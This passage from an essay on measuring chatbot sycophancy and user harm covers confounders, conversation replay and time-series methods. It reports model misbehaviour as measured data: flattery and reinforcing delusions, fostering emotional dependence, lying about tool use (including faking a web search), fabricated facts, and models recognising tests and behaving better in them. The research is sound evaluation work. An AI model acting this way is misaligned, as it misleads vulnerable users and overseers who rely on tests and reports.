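The explanation about fewer complaints can be roughly checked against the monthly figures. The thumbs-up share of ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Suppose this happened only because complaints about basic mistakes disappeared. Of every 1,000 ratings in December, 728 were positive and 272 negative. Removing 130 complaints leaves 870 ratings, of which 728 (83.7%) are positive. If 20 of the original 1,000 conversations were flagged and none of those was among the 130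 removed, the flagged share rises from 2% to 2.3%.

The disappearance of complaints could therefore raise the flagged share by about 15% of its earlier level, but not double it. The effect would be larger if people had also stopped praising good code. The monthly samples can't show whether they did, because the researchers drew the same number of conversations each month regardless of how many ratings users submitted. The total number of ratings each month would show whether flagged conversations had increased or other ratings had decreased.

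Selective rating also weakens the finding that flagged conversations receive more thumbs-up than the average of 79.8%. In an invented example, flattery makes users less satisfied but looks more popular:

| | Frank replies | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 8,000, of whom 2% rate | 6,000, of whom 4% rate |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000, of whom 4% rate | 4,000, of whom 2% rate |
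| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 160 and 80 | 240 and 80 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 67% | 75% |

This could happen if people who feel relieved press thumbs-up, while people who feel uneasy about a flattering reply close the window without leaving feedback. It is easier to complain about broken code.

Pooling the months also makes flagged conversations look more popular than they are, because both thumbs-up and flags became more common over time. Suppose that 2% of rated conversations were flagged in December 2024, when 72.8% of ratings were positive, and 5% in July 2025, when 83.7% were. Suppose also that flagged and unflagged conversations were equally popular within each month. With equal samples from the two months, 80.6% of the flagged conversations would have a thumbs-up, compared with 78.3% of all conversations, only because more of the flagged conversations come from July. Sharma and colleagues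 found the same pattern in every topic, which makes it unlikely that topic explains their result. Comparing conversations within the same month would control for timing.

Timing also affects the study's correlations between each topic's monthly share of conversations and its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. The researchers describe the positive correlations in the riskiest topics as consistent with users preferring such conversations, while warning about confounders. But two measures that both rise steadily for fourteen months will have a correlation close to 1, whatever the reason for each rise. If one rises while the other falls, the correlation will be close to −1, and software's share of the ratings was falling. It would be more informative to test whether a topic grows more than usual in the months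 when its rate rises more than usual.

### How new users can change the average

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users are vulnerable, and that the classifier flags 20% of their conversations and 1% of everyone else's. If everyone chats equally often, the overall rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

If the vulnerable share then doubles to 10%, the rate becomes

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

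Flags have risen by almost half, although the assistant treats each group exactly as before. The cause is a composition shift, a change in who or what makes up the data.

Standardisation removes it by calculating what the overall rate would have been if the mix had stayed the same. The analyst weights each group's new rate by its old share, here 5% and 95%. The table shows this calculation for three different changes.

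| | Vulnerable users | Flag rate among them | Overall rate | Standardised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 20% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| More vulnerable users arrive | 10% | 20% | 2.9% | 1.95% |
| The assistant flatters vulnerable users more | 5% | 30% | 2.45% | 2.45% |
| Vulnerable users ask for more flattery | 5% | 30% | 2.45% | 2.45% |

Standardisation correctly shows that only the mix changed in the second row. But the last two rows are identical, so it can't distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in the people within a group. It also can't distinguish these explanations for the rise that Sharma and colleagues found within high-risk topics.

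Sycophancy rates differ enough between topics that a change in the mix of topics can noticeably change the overall rate. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships, which made up 12% of these conversations, and 38% for spirituality. The rate for all other topics combined, excluding only relationships, was therefore about 6.8%. If the share of relationship conversations doubled to 24%, overall sycophancy would rise from 9% to about 11% with no change in Claude.

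Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to users pushing back against Claude's first answer. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of the others, and the sycophancy rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without. By the same arithmetic, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point, while the actual gap is about 18 points. Pushback can therefore explain much of the gap only if it leads to sycophancy far more often in relationship conversations than in others.

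Anthropic counted each user once in that study. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so a few people can raise the rate by chatting or rating more often.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether trends come from new users or from existing users changing. It studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, when simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the about 12,000 individual users it followed barely changed, and people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Shifts in the whole population were about three times as large as the changes within users, so the population figures alone would overstate how much people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

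If Claude's users were similar to those Hicke and Tomlinson studied, the arrival of different people would be a more likely explanation than growing trust among existing users. But Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as task type and sentence length, and a person might keep writing the same kind of sentence while becoming much more willing to talk about their marriage. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) suggests that changes in prompts over time may reflect users' changing expectations as well as a drift in topics.

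A flat average can also hide a change in users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that typical input length stayed broadly stable over a year, although newer users tended to send longer inputs than earlier ones. Each request counted equally in the overall figure, so heavy users influenced it more.

### Vulnerability that the assistant brings out

Standardising by vulnerability requires knowing which users are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues judged this from the conversation, which the assistant had helped to shape. A warmer assistant may encourage people to mention a bereavement or an abusive partner when they otherwise wouldn't have.

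Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are in a crisis throughout the year. With the old version, 50 of them mention it, and with a warmer new version, all 100 do. The classifier flags 20% of conversations in which the user mentions a crisis and 1% of the rest. The overall rate then rises from 1.95% to 2.9%, as it did when more vulnerable users arrived. This time the new version caused the whole rise, but an analyst who standardised by apparent vulnerability would get 1.95% in both periods and conclude that the new version had no effect.

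Apparent vulnerability is a post-treatment variable here, like time spent in the voice trial. Leaving it out of the analysis doesn't fully solve the problem, because more vulnerable people may really have arrived. The analyst needs a measure of vulnerability from before people used the new version. It could come from a survey, or from conversations before the release if the company had permission to link them.

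*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used a standard questionnaire to identify participants with symptoms of depression, then examined their ChatGPT histories. On average, mental health was the topic of 5.7% of conversations for people above the questionnaire's usual cut-off, compared with 3.1% for the others. A survey can therefore identify depression that a classifier reading one conversation at a time would miss in most of a person's conversations.

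People above the cut-off also disclosed more about themselves when they talked about health. In a random sample of conversations on other subjects, the study found no reliable difference in how sycophantic ChatGPT was towards the two groups. This is some evidence that ChatGPT responded to what people told it and did not treat depressed people differently in every conversation. But participants completed the questionnaire after the conversations, so their use of ChatGPT could have affected their scores.

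### School terms and holidays

The rise in flagged Claude conversations began at about the time many schools and universities break up for the summer. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year. In the summer they send more than 180 million a week, a fall of about 60%.

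When students send fewer messages about coursework, other messages make up a larger share of the total. Suppose that in May there are 460 coursework messages for every 1,500 others, and the classifier flags 30 of the others and none of the coursework. The flagged rate is 30 of 1,960, or 1.5%. In July, with only 180 coursework messages and the same 1,500 others, it is 30 of 1,680, or 1.8%. The rate has risen by about a sixth because students on holiday send fewer coursework messages.

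Use fell steeply in the relevant weeks of 2025, at least on one platform. Futurism reported that ChatGPT use through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, peaked at 97.4 billion tokens (units of text) on 27 May. It averaged 79.6 billion a day in May and 36.7 billion in June. Futurism linked the fall to the end of the school year, but OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, so some users may have switched to another company's model.

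*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2025. Science and language learning became less popular in the summer, while entertainment became more popular. Conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day, and philosophical questions were more common late at night. Over the whole period, programming fell the most in popularity, while society, culture and history rose the most. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think that existing users had broadened their habits and that newer users were less technical. They ranked topics by popularity but did not report each topic's share of conversations, so their results show the direction of these changes but not how much they would alter an overall rate.

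Season can also distort a comparison between two short periods. Sharma and colleagues took their main sample from the week before Christmas week, when many students have exams and some people dread seeing their families. Comparing that week with one in July would mix the effect of any new model with that of the season.

The simplest check is to look at the same months in earlier years. Suppose flags rise from 2% to 3% between May and August, a factor of 1.5. If they rose from 1% to 1.2% over the same months the year before, a factor of 1.2, season may account for that much, which leaves a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 to explain. This assumes that the seasonal pattern is stable, which may not be true if students made up a much larger share of users the year before, or if the company also released a new model that earlier summer.

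In the Claude data, only October and November can be compared across years. Rates were higher in the second autumn than in the first, so a yearly cycle can't explain the whole rise, though it could still explain why the rise became steep in June. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs increased in the summer and then partly declined. This looks more like a seasonal pattern, but one summer isn't enough to establish it.

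Outcomes can also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020), a study of a text-based crisis counselling service, reports that 28% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. A counsellor who worked only mornings could therefore have worse outcomes than an equally good colleague who worked afternoons. The researchers therefore compared counsellors on the same shift, since the service assigned conversations to them at random. A company can compare two versions of an assistant in the same way if it runs both at once, but not if it replaces one with the other overnight.

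### Product changes released with a model

Companies often change other parts of a product at around the time they release a model. Even when the new model does cause part of a rise in flags, these changes may cause the rest:

- **System prompts.** These are the hidden instructions that a company gives the model before each conversation. A new line telling it to be encouraging could increase flattery without any new training.
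- **Memory.** An assistant that remembers earlier conversations knows more about the user's opinions, and the experiments with user profiles described earlier found that such information increased inappropriate agreement.
- **Voice.** In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of the turns in audio conversations, a much larger share than in text. Making voice easier to use could therefore increase companionship even with the same model.
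- **Usage limits.** Many of the severe patterns that Sharma and colleagues describe developed over dozens of exchanges, and some over more than 200. A higher message limit gives such conversations time to develop, and a lower one cuts them off.
- **Age checks.** The instructions for screening conversations in their study list being under 18 as a sign of vulnerability. If a company removed minors, flags could fall because those users had gone.
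- **Routing.** Some products choose a model for each message. If a company sends emotional messages to its most careful model, that model will have the most distressed users and may look the most harmful.

New features can also lower the rate of flagged messages. OpenAI reports that multimedia use grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after it released a new image generator in April 2026. If few of these messages are flagged, they reduce the overall rate without making any conversation safer.

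Sometimes the model and its audience change together. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked themes in a large Reddit forum and found that the share of posts about attachment to AI or AI companionship rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. It dates the turning point to 13 May 2024, though the change in trend was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI announced GPT-4o that day and said free users of ChatGPT would get it too. The increase could therefore reflect a more engaging model, a larger audience or the publicity.

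Even when a new model causes a trend, it can be hard to tell which change to the model was responsible. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than its predecessor in tests, but Anthropic said it could not tell how much the new training data on relationships had contributed, because many things change between generations.

Separating the effects of changes within a release matters when someone blames the model or tries to decide what to fix, but not when the question is only whether the release as a whole made people worse off. A dated record of every change, with the countries, devices and subscription plans it reached, can narrow down the possible causes. If a company introduces voice only on phones but flags rise equally on desktop computers, voice is unlikely to be the main reason.

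### Changes in the classifier

A company may also replace the classifier it uses to label conversations. Sharma and colleagues compared two candidates with human ratings on 350 judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human label exactly 74% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 76%, but Opus was wrong by more than one step on the four-step scale in 3.7% of cases, and Sonnet in 9.7%. Errors of that size can turn a harmless conversation into a flagged one. Because harmless conversations greatly outnumber the others, switching between these classifiers could change the measured rate substantially.

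To correct for a change of classifier, analysts can score old conversations again with the current one. Suppose the old classifier flagged 2% of conversations in spring and the new one flags 3% in autumn. If the new one flags 2.8% of the spring conversations, most of the apparent rise comes from the change of classifier. A company that deletes ordinary conversations could keep a small set, with users' permission, and score it again whenever it changes the classifier or the classifier's instructions.

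This problem does not explain the Claude trend, because the researchers applied the same classifiers to every month. But an unchanged classifier can still make different mistakes when the conversations change. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky, and that the classifier flags 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1.8% of all conversations. If conversations become longer or the assistant's style becomes more emphatic, and the classifier starts to flag 2% of the harmless ones, the total rises to about 2.8% even though the share of risky conversations has not changed. To detect this, people have to label a fresh sample from each period, ideally without knowing which period or model each conversation comes from.

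### Outcomes the assistant could not affect

Analysts can also check for a change in something that the assistant could not have affected but that a change in users or season would. Epidemiologists call this a negative-control outcome. A new user's first message is a good candidate, since the user writes it before the assistant has replied.

Suppose that flags rise from 2% to 3%, a factor of 1.5, while the share of new users whose first message mentions a personal crisis rises from 4% to 5%, a factor of 1.25. The assistant's replies can't have caused the rise in first messages about a crisis, so different people must be arriving, or the same kinds of people are arriving with different problems. If flags increase in proportion to the share of users in crisis, the change in users explains a factor of 1.25 and leaves a factor of 1.2 for other explanations.

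The control has to be sensitive to the suspected confounder. A steady share of first messages in French, for example, would be little evidence of whether more distressed people had joined. A new version can also affect first messages indirectly, if it becomes known as a good listener and attracts people who need one.

Sharma and colleagues could try a version of this check on their existing data, because a rated conversation includes everything before the rated reply. They could score only the user's opening message and see whether vulnerability rose there too. But users submit feedback anonymously, so the researchers may be unable to separate new users from returning ones. More distress in opening messages could then mean that more vulnerable people had started using Claude, or that months of sympathetic replies had led existing users to confide in it.

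## Replaying old conversations with a new model

Scoring only users' opening messages can show whether the users have changed, while conversation replay tests whether the assistant has. A researcher takes a real conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has another model write the next reply. A classifier then grades the original reply and the new one by the same standard. Because both models answer the same messages, a difference between their replies can't come from new users, school holidays or any other composition shift.

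In the invented example from the start, flags rose from 20 per thousand conversations in April to 30 in August, after the company released a new version in May. If the company has kept conversations from both months, it can have each version answer both sets. For simplicity, suppose it grades one reply per conversation.

| Flags per 1,000 | April conversations | August conversations |
|---|---|---|
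| Old version | 20 | 27 |
| New version | 22 | 30 |

Most of the rise, seven or eight flags per thousand, comes from changes in what the conversations contained by August. The new version adds two or three. It may also have influenced the content of the August conversations, because it wrote the earlier replies in them.

Replay tests the first of the four premises, that the assistant behaves differently. It cannot by itself measure effects on users, since no user reads the new replies.

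### OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models

Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested these forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they reply. The team used conversations with each model to forecast the behaviour of the next, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use.

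They write the forecast as

*r*꜀(X → Y)

which is the share of replies showing behaviour *c* when model X answers conversations that users had with model Y. The rate once X is in real use is *r*꜀(X). For example, GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 25.1, and after its release it was 39.0. Replay correctly predicted a rise but underestimated it.

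The team sampled user messages at random, so longer conversations were more likely to be selected. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and people who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the conversations in which manipulation would matter most.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and cover nine of the 20 categories. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in seven (54%). Three of the existing tests' six errors concerned extremism, where no model failed the tests and they therefore predicted no change. When the researchers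 included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with replay correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The second comparison was with a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The team had publicly preregistered the hypothesis that replay would do better for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did very well on lying about tools, where its forecast was 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. It did badly on fabricated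 facts, where its forecast was 127 and the actual rate was 322, up from 268. These two results almost cancelled out in the scoring.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories picked because their rates changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

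The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Separating faults in the replay from changes in the conversations

A forecast can fail because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the replay didn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. To tell these apart, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

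*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first bracket compares the same model's answers to conversations from two periods under the same conditions, so its ratio reflects the change in conversations. The second bracket keeps the model and the period the same, so its ratio reflects only the difference between the replay's conditions and those in ChatGPT. The two errors can cancel by luck, giving a perfect forecast if, for example, one ratio is 0.5 and the other is 2.

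Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live product. With a perfect reproduction of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return something different a month later. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background information, a third model picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

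The remaining factor of 2.5 means that the same model, under the same conditions, could misbehave up to about 2.5 times as often or as rarely depending on whose conversations it answered. Chance probably explains part of this, since many of the behaviours are rare. Still, a shift of that size could make a trend in usage data rise from 20 flags per thousand to 50 with no change in the assistant.

The decomposition also shows why a company should replay the old model as well as the new one. Suppose an old version's logs contain 20 flags per thousand, but that version produces 26 when it answers the same messages in the replay software. If the new version also produces 26, comparing it with the logs would suggest a 30% rise that comes entirely from the software.

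### Variation while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also compared weekly rates of misbehaviour for each model. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the differences between models were larger.

The researchers warn that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the weekly variation may therefore come from the assistant rather than its users. Chance must also contribute. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations from just over seven weeks, so a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and that count could easily double or halve by chance.

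A naive before-and-after comparison attributes the whole change at a release to the new model. If a rate often moves by a factor of 1.5 when there is no release, a rise by a factor of 1.4 after a release is weak evidence that the model caused it. A simple check is to calculate the same change for weeks without a release. If six of 19 such changes are at least as large as the one at the release, the release doesn't stand out, although a tenfold jump would.

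The caveat about system prompts also applies to the naive comparison, since companies often change settings around a release. Larger samples would reduce the role of chance but would not remove the effects of changes in settings or users.

Replay could help identify the source of weekly variation. A company could run one fixed set of conversations through the live product every week. The users' messages would be identical each time, so any change beyond chance would have to come from the model, its settings or its tools.

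### Emotional reliance and delusional beliefs

Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories. The closest is "Emotional Reliance", which Williams and colleagues define as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between user and assistant. "Mental Health" is also relevant because it covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

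| Replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

In both categories, replay predicted a slight fall, but the real rate rose. The mental health forecast rests on only about half a dozen cases, so chance could explain its error. The error for emotional reliance is more serious, because the real rate was three times the forecast. Changes in conversations put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the replay's conditions must account for at least part of this error.

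This is a single release, but it is a reason not to assume that the study's overall accuracy holds for manipulation. Many of the 20 categories, such as sexual content or graphic violence, depend less on how a relationship with the user has developed than manipulation does.

Replay is still attractive for studying flattery, because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. The team gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests.

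OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The severe risks that Sharma and colleagues found in 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,000 Claude conversations are probably common enough to measure, even though the rate per reply would be lower.

### Anthropic's stress test and the choice of openings

Anthropic used replay to study sycophancy in its April 2026 guidance study. It selected conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave part of each conversation to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which read the earlier replies as their own (a technique called prefilling). A classifier judged whether each model pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

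Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell in other areas. In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

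The earlier sycophancy rates for personal guidance come from a random sample of ordinary conversations. They can't serve as a benchmark for the stress test because it uses conversations selected for past failures, and that selection affects the result.

Suppose that a model flatters the user in 60% of its replies to 100 difficult openings, and in 5% of its replies to 900 easy ones. It will produce 60 + 45 = 105 flattering replies. If researchers select those 105 openings and have the same model answer them again, it will flatter in 60% of the 60 and 5% of the 45, or about 38 in all. The rate has fallen from 100% to 36%, although the model is the same. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flattering reply to a given opening,

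expected rate on the second attempt = average of *p*² / average of *p*

This is another case of regression to the mean. Classifier errors make it worse, because if the classifier flagged the original reply by mistake, it will probably rate the new model's reply better.

Having the old model answer the selected openings again removes this part of the error, and the comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 may also remove it. But a bias remains if the new model has different weaknesses. Suppose it flatters in 60% of replies to a different set of 100 openings and in 5% of replies to the other 900. Both models are equally sycophantic overall, at 10.5%. But on the 105 openings where the old model failed, the new model will flatter about eight times, while the old model will flatter about 38 times when it answers them again.

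OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem in the company's own tests. It reports that two older models refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI says this is expected because it designed the attacks to get past earlier models.

Continuing from a sycophantic conversation makes it harder for the new model to behave well. A model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving. In an earlier account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic explains that a similar test on self-harm measures whether a new model can recover from an older one's poor replies, rather than how well it would handle the conversation from the start.

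That earlier work also tested sycophancy on a broad set of older conversations that weren't selected for failures. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations, all three had scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model, Opus 4.1. Anthropic attributes the poor replay results partly to a trade-off with warmth, and says that Haiku's greater tendency to push back could feel excessive to users. Some of the unselected conversations may have needed no correction, so Opus didn't necessarily flatter people in the other 90%.

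Nothing guarantees that the two distortions cancel out. A few extra comparisons would show how large each one is:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The old model answers the selected openings again | How far the rate falls by chance |
| Both models answer openings on which the new model failed | How much the choice of failures favours the new model |
| Both models answer only the first message of each selected conversation | How much the flattering history holds them back |
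| Both models answer a random sample of openings | Which is more sycophantic in typical conversations |

A random sample of old conversations is the most useful baseline, because it avoids the selection bias and includes flattering histories only as often as they occur, but it requires more conversations when the behaviour is rare. A company can include extra risky openings if it chooses them by what the user wrote, not by how the old model replied, and then weights the results to match ordinary use.

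Even a perfect comparison would show only that one model as a whole is less sycophantic than another. Anthropic couldn't tell how much its new training data on relationships had contributed to the difference. Measuring that would take a counterfactual, such as an otherwise identical model trained without the data.

### Openings shaped by the old model

Replay fairly compares the two models' next replies, but in real use the new model would also have written the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 users bring up a suspicion about someone they know. The old model questions such suspicions early on, so only 20 users are convinced of an elaborate plot by the tenth message. With the new model, 100 would be. Once a user is convinced, either model endorses the plot half the time. If researchers replay the old conversations from the tenth message, each model will endorse a plot in 10 of them, but in real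 use the new model would do so in 50.

The conversation so far is a mediator, meaning that part of the new version's effect passes through it. Replay holds the conversation fixed, so it leaves that part out. Replay can also overestimate manipulation if the new version would have led conversations in a safer direction.

Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for the behaviours they tracked, but less so for the spirals of validation in the Claude data, many of which took dozens of exchanges to develop.

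The result of a replay can depend heavily on where in a conversation it starts. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a small study by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, a language model played a trusting, suggestible user in 56 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The topics included conspiracy theories and the beginnings of mania. In ChatGPT, both models reinforced delusions and escalated the drama to a similar degree in the first few turns, but they differed starkly in the second half. A replay that used only early messages would have shown little difference between them.

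Replay also can't show how people adapt to a model over weeks. They may learn which questions get a pleasing answer, confide more in a version they trust, or stop using the model. Measuring these changes requires giving different versions to real users, for instance in a randomised rollout.

### The developer interface and the chat product

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages to a model directly, but ordinary users type into a product such as ChatGPT, which adds its own system prompt, safety filters and tools. Kirgis and colleagues tested both routes, with 14 conversations per combination of model and route. Research assistants copied messages into ChatGPT by hand and scored every reply. The scores in the table reflect how often and how strongly a behaviour appeared.

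| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 both through the API and in ChatGPT, so the API gave the right ranking but exaggerated the gap. GPT-4o's negative score was about 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times in ChatGPT. For sycophancy alone, the differences between the API and ChatGPT were small enough to be chance. Sycophancy was also hard to score, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the two human graders.

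An API can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts. Positive behaviours included disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. In August, negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones. In October, positive behaviours were more common by a similar margin. OpenAI had launched an updated version of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model on 3 October, which may explain the reversal.

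Researchers who replay conversations should run both models at about the same time, with the product's settings, and record the exact versions. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of an unannounced update for a difference between the two models.

### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers can rarely obtain a company's logs. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better in a given category, they were right 63.9%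 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. The forecasts can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are far too imprecise to detect a 50% rise in flattery.

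Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Grading without the model's private reasoning, as outsiders usually must, had a smaller effect, raising the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The missing reasoning may matter even less for sycophancy, which graders can often judge from the reply alone.

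Researchers outside OpenAI may get worse results. Sheahan and Carroll work there and could replay the conversations with the same safety systems as the live product, while most researchers have only the API.

Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results on Petri, Anthropic's set of simulated tests, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

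WildChat is a poor place to look for slowly growing delusions or dependence on an assistant. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Researchers could instead ask people to donate longer and more recent chat histories, as the studies of Character.AI and ChatGPT users did. But people who are ashamed of how much they rely on a chatbot may be the least willing to donate.

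## Sudden version changes seen from outside the company

Researchers outside a company can rarely replay its recent logs, and replay leaves out how users react. But when a company changes or withdraws a version overnight, anyone can read what users post about the change. Users don't choose its date, so it reaches them regardless of how they are feeling that week. This isn't true in studies of new users, because people may start using a companion app when they are in distress.

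### Jumps and trends

An interrupted time series compares the course of a measure before and after a dated change. The basic model is

*y* = *a* + *b* × day + *c* × after + *d* × days since the change + error

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "days since the change" stays at 0 until the change happens. The coefficient *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the immediate jump in level, and *d* is the change in the trend.

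Suppose the share of a forum's posts that express distress rises steadily from 2.0% to 2.9% over 90 days. The company then changes its chatbot, and the share jumps to 4.0%, then falls by 0.05 percentage points a day. The old trend would have reached 2.9% that day, so the jump is 1.1 points. Comparing 4.0% with the earlier average of about 2.45% would give 1.55 points, which wrongly includes the rise that was already under way. The trend changes from +0.01 to −0.05 points a day, so the share returns to the level the old trend predicts after about 18 days.

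These estimates are causal only if the old trend would have continued without the change. A price rise or an alarming news story on the same day would break this assumption, and so would users reacting before the change takes effect. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that minors would lose open-ended chat in late November. If its forums were already in uproar in early November, an analyst who dates the change to late November will treat part of the reaction as the old trend and underestimate the jump. The population of posters also has to be stable, because a change in who posts can raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody feels worse.

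A comparison series helps rule out events that affect everyone. If distress also rises by 0.4 points that day in forums unconnected with the chatbot, only 0.7 points of the 1.1-point rise are left to explain.

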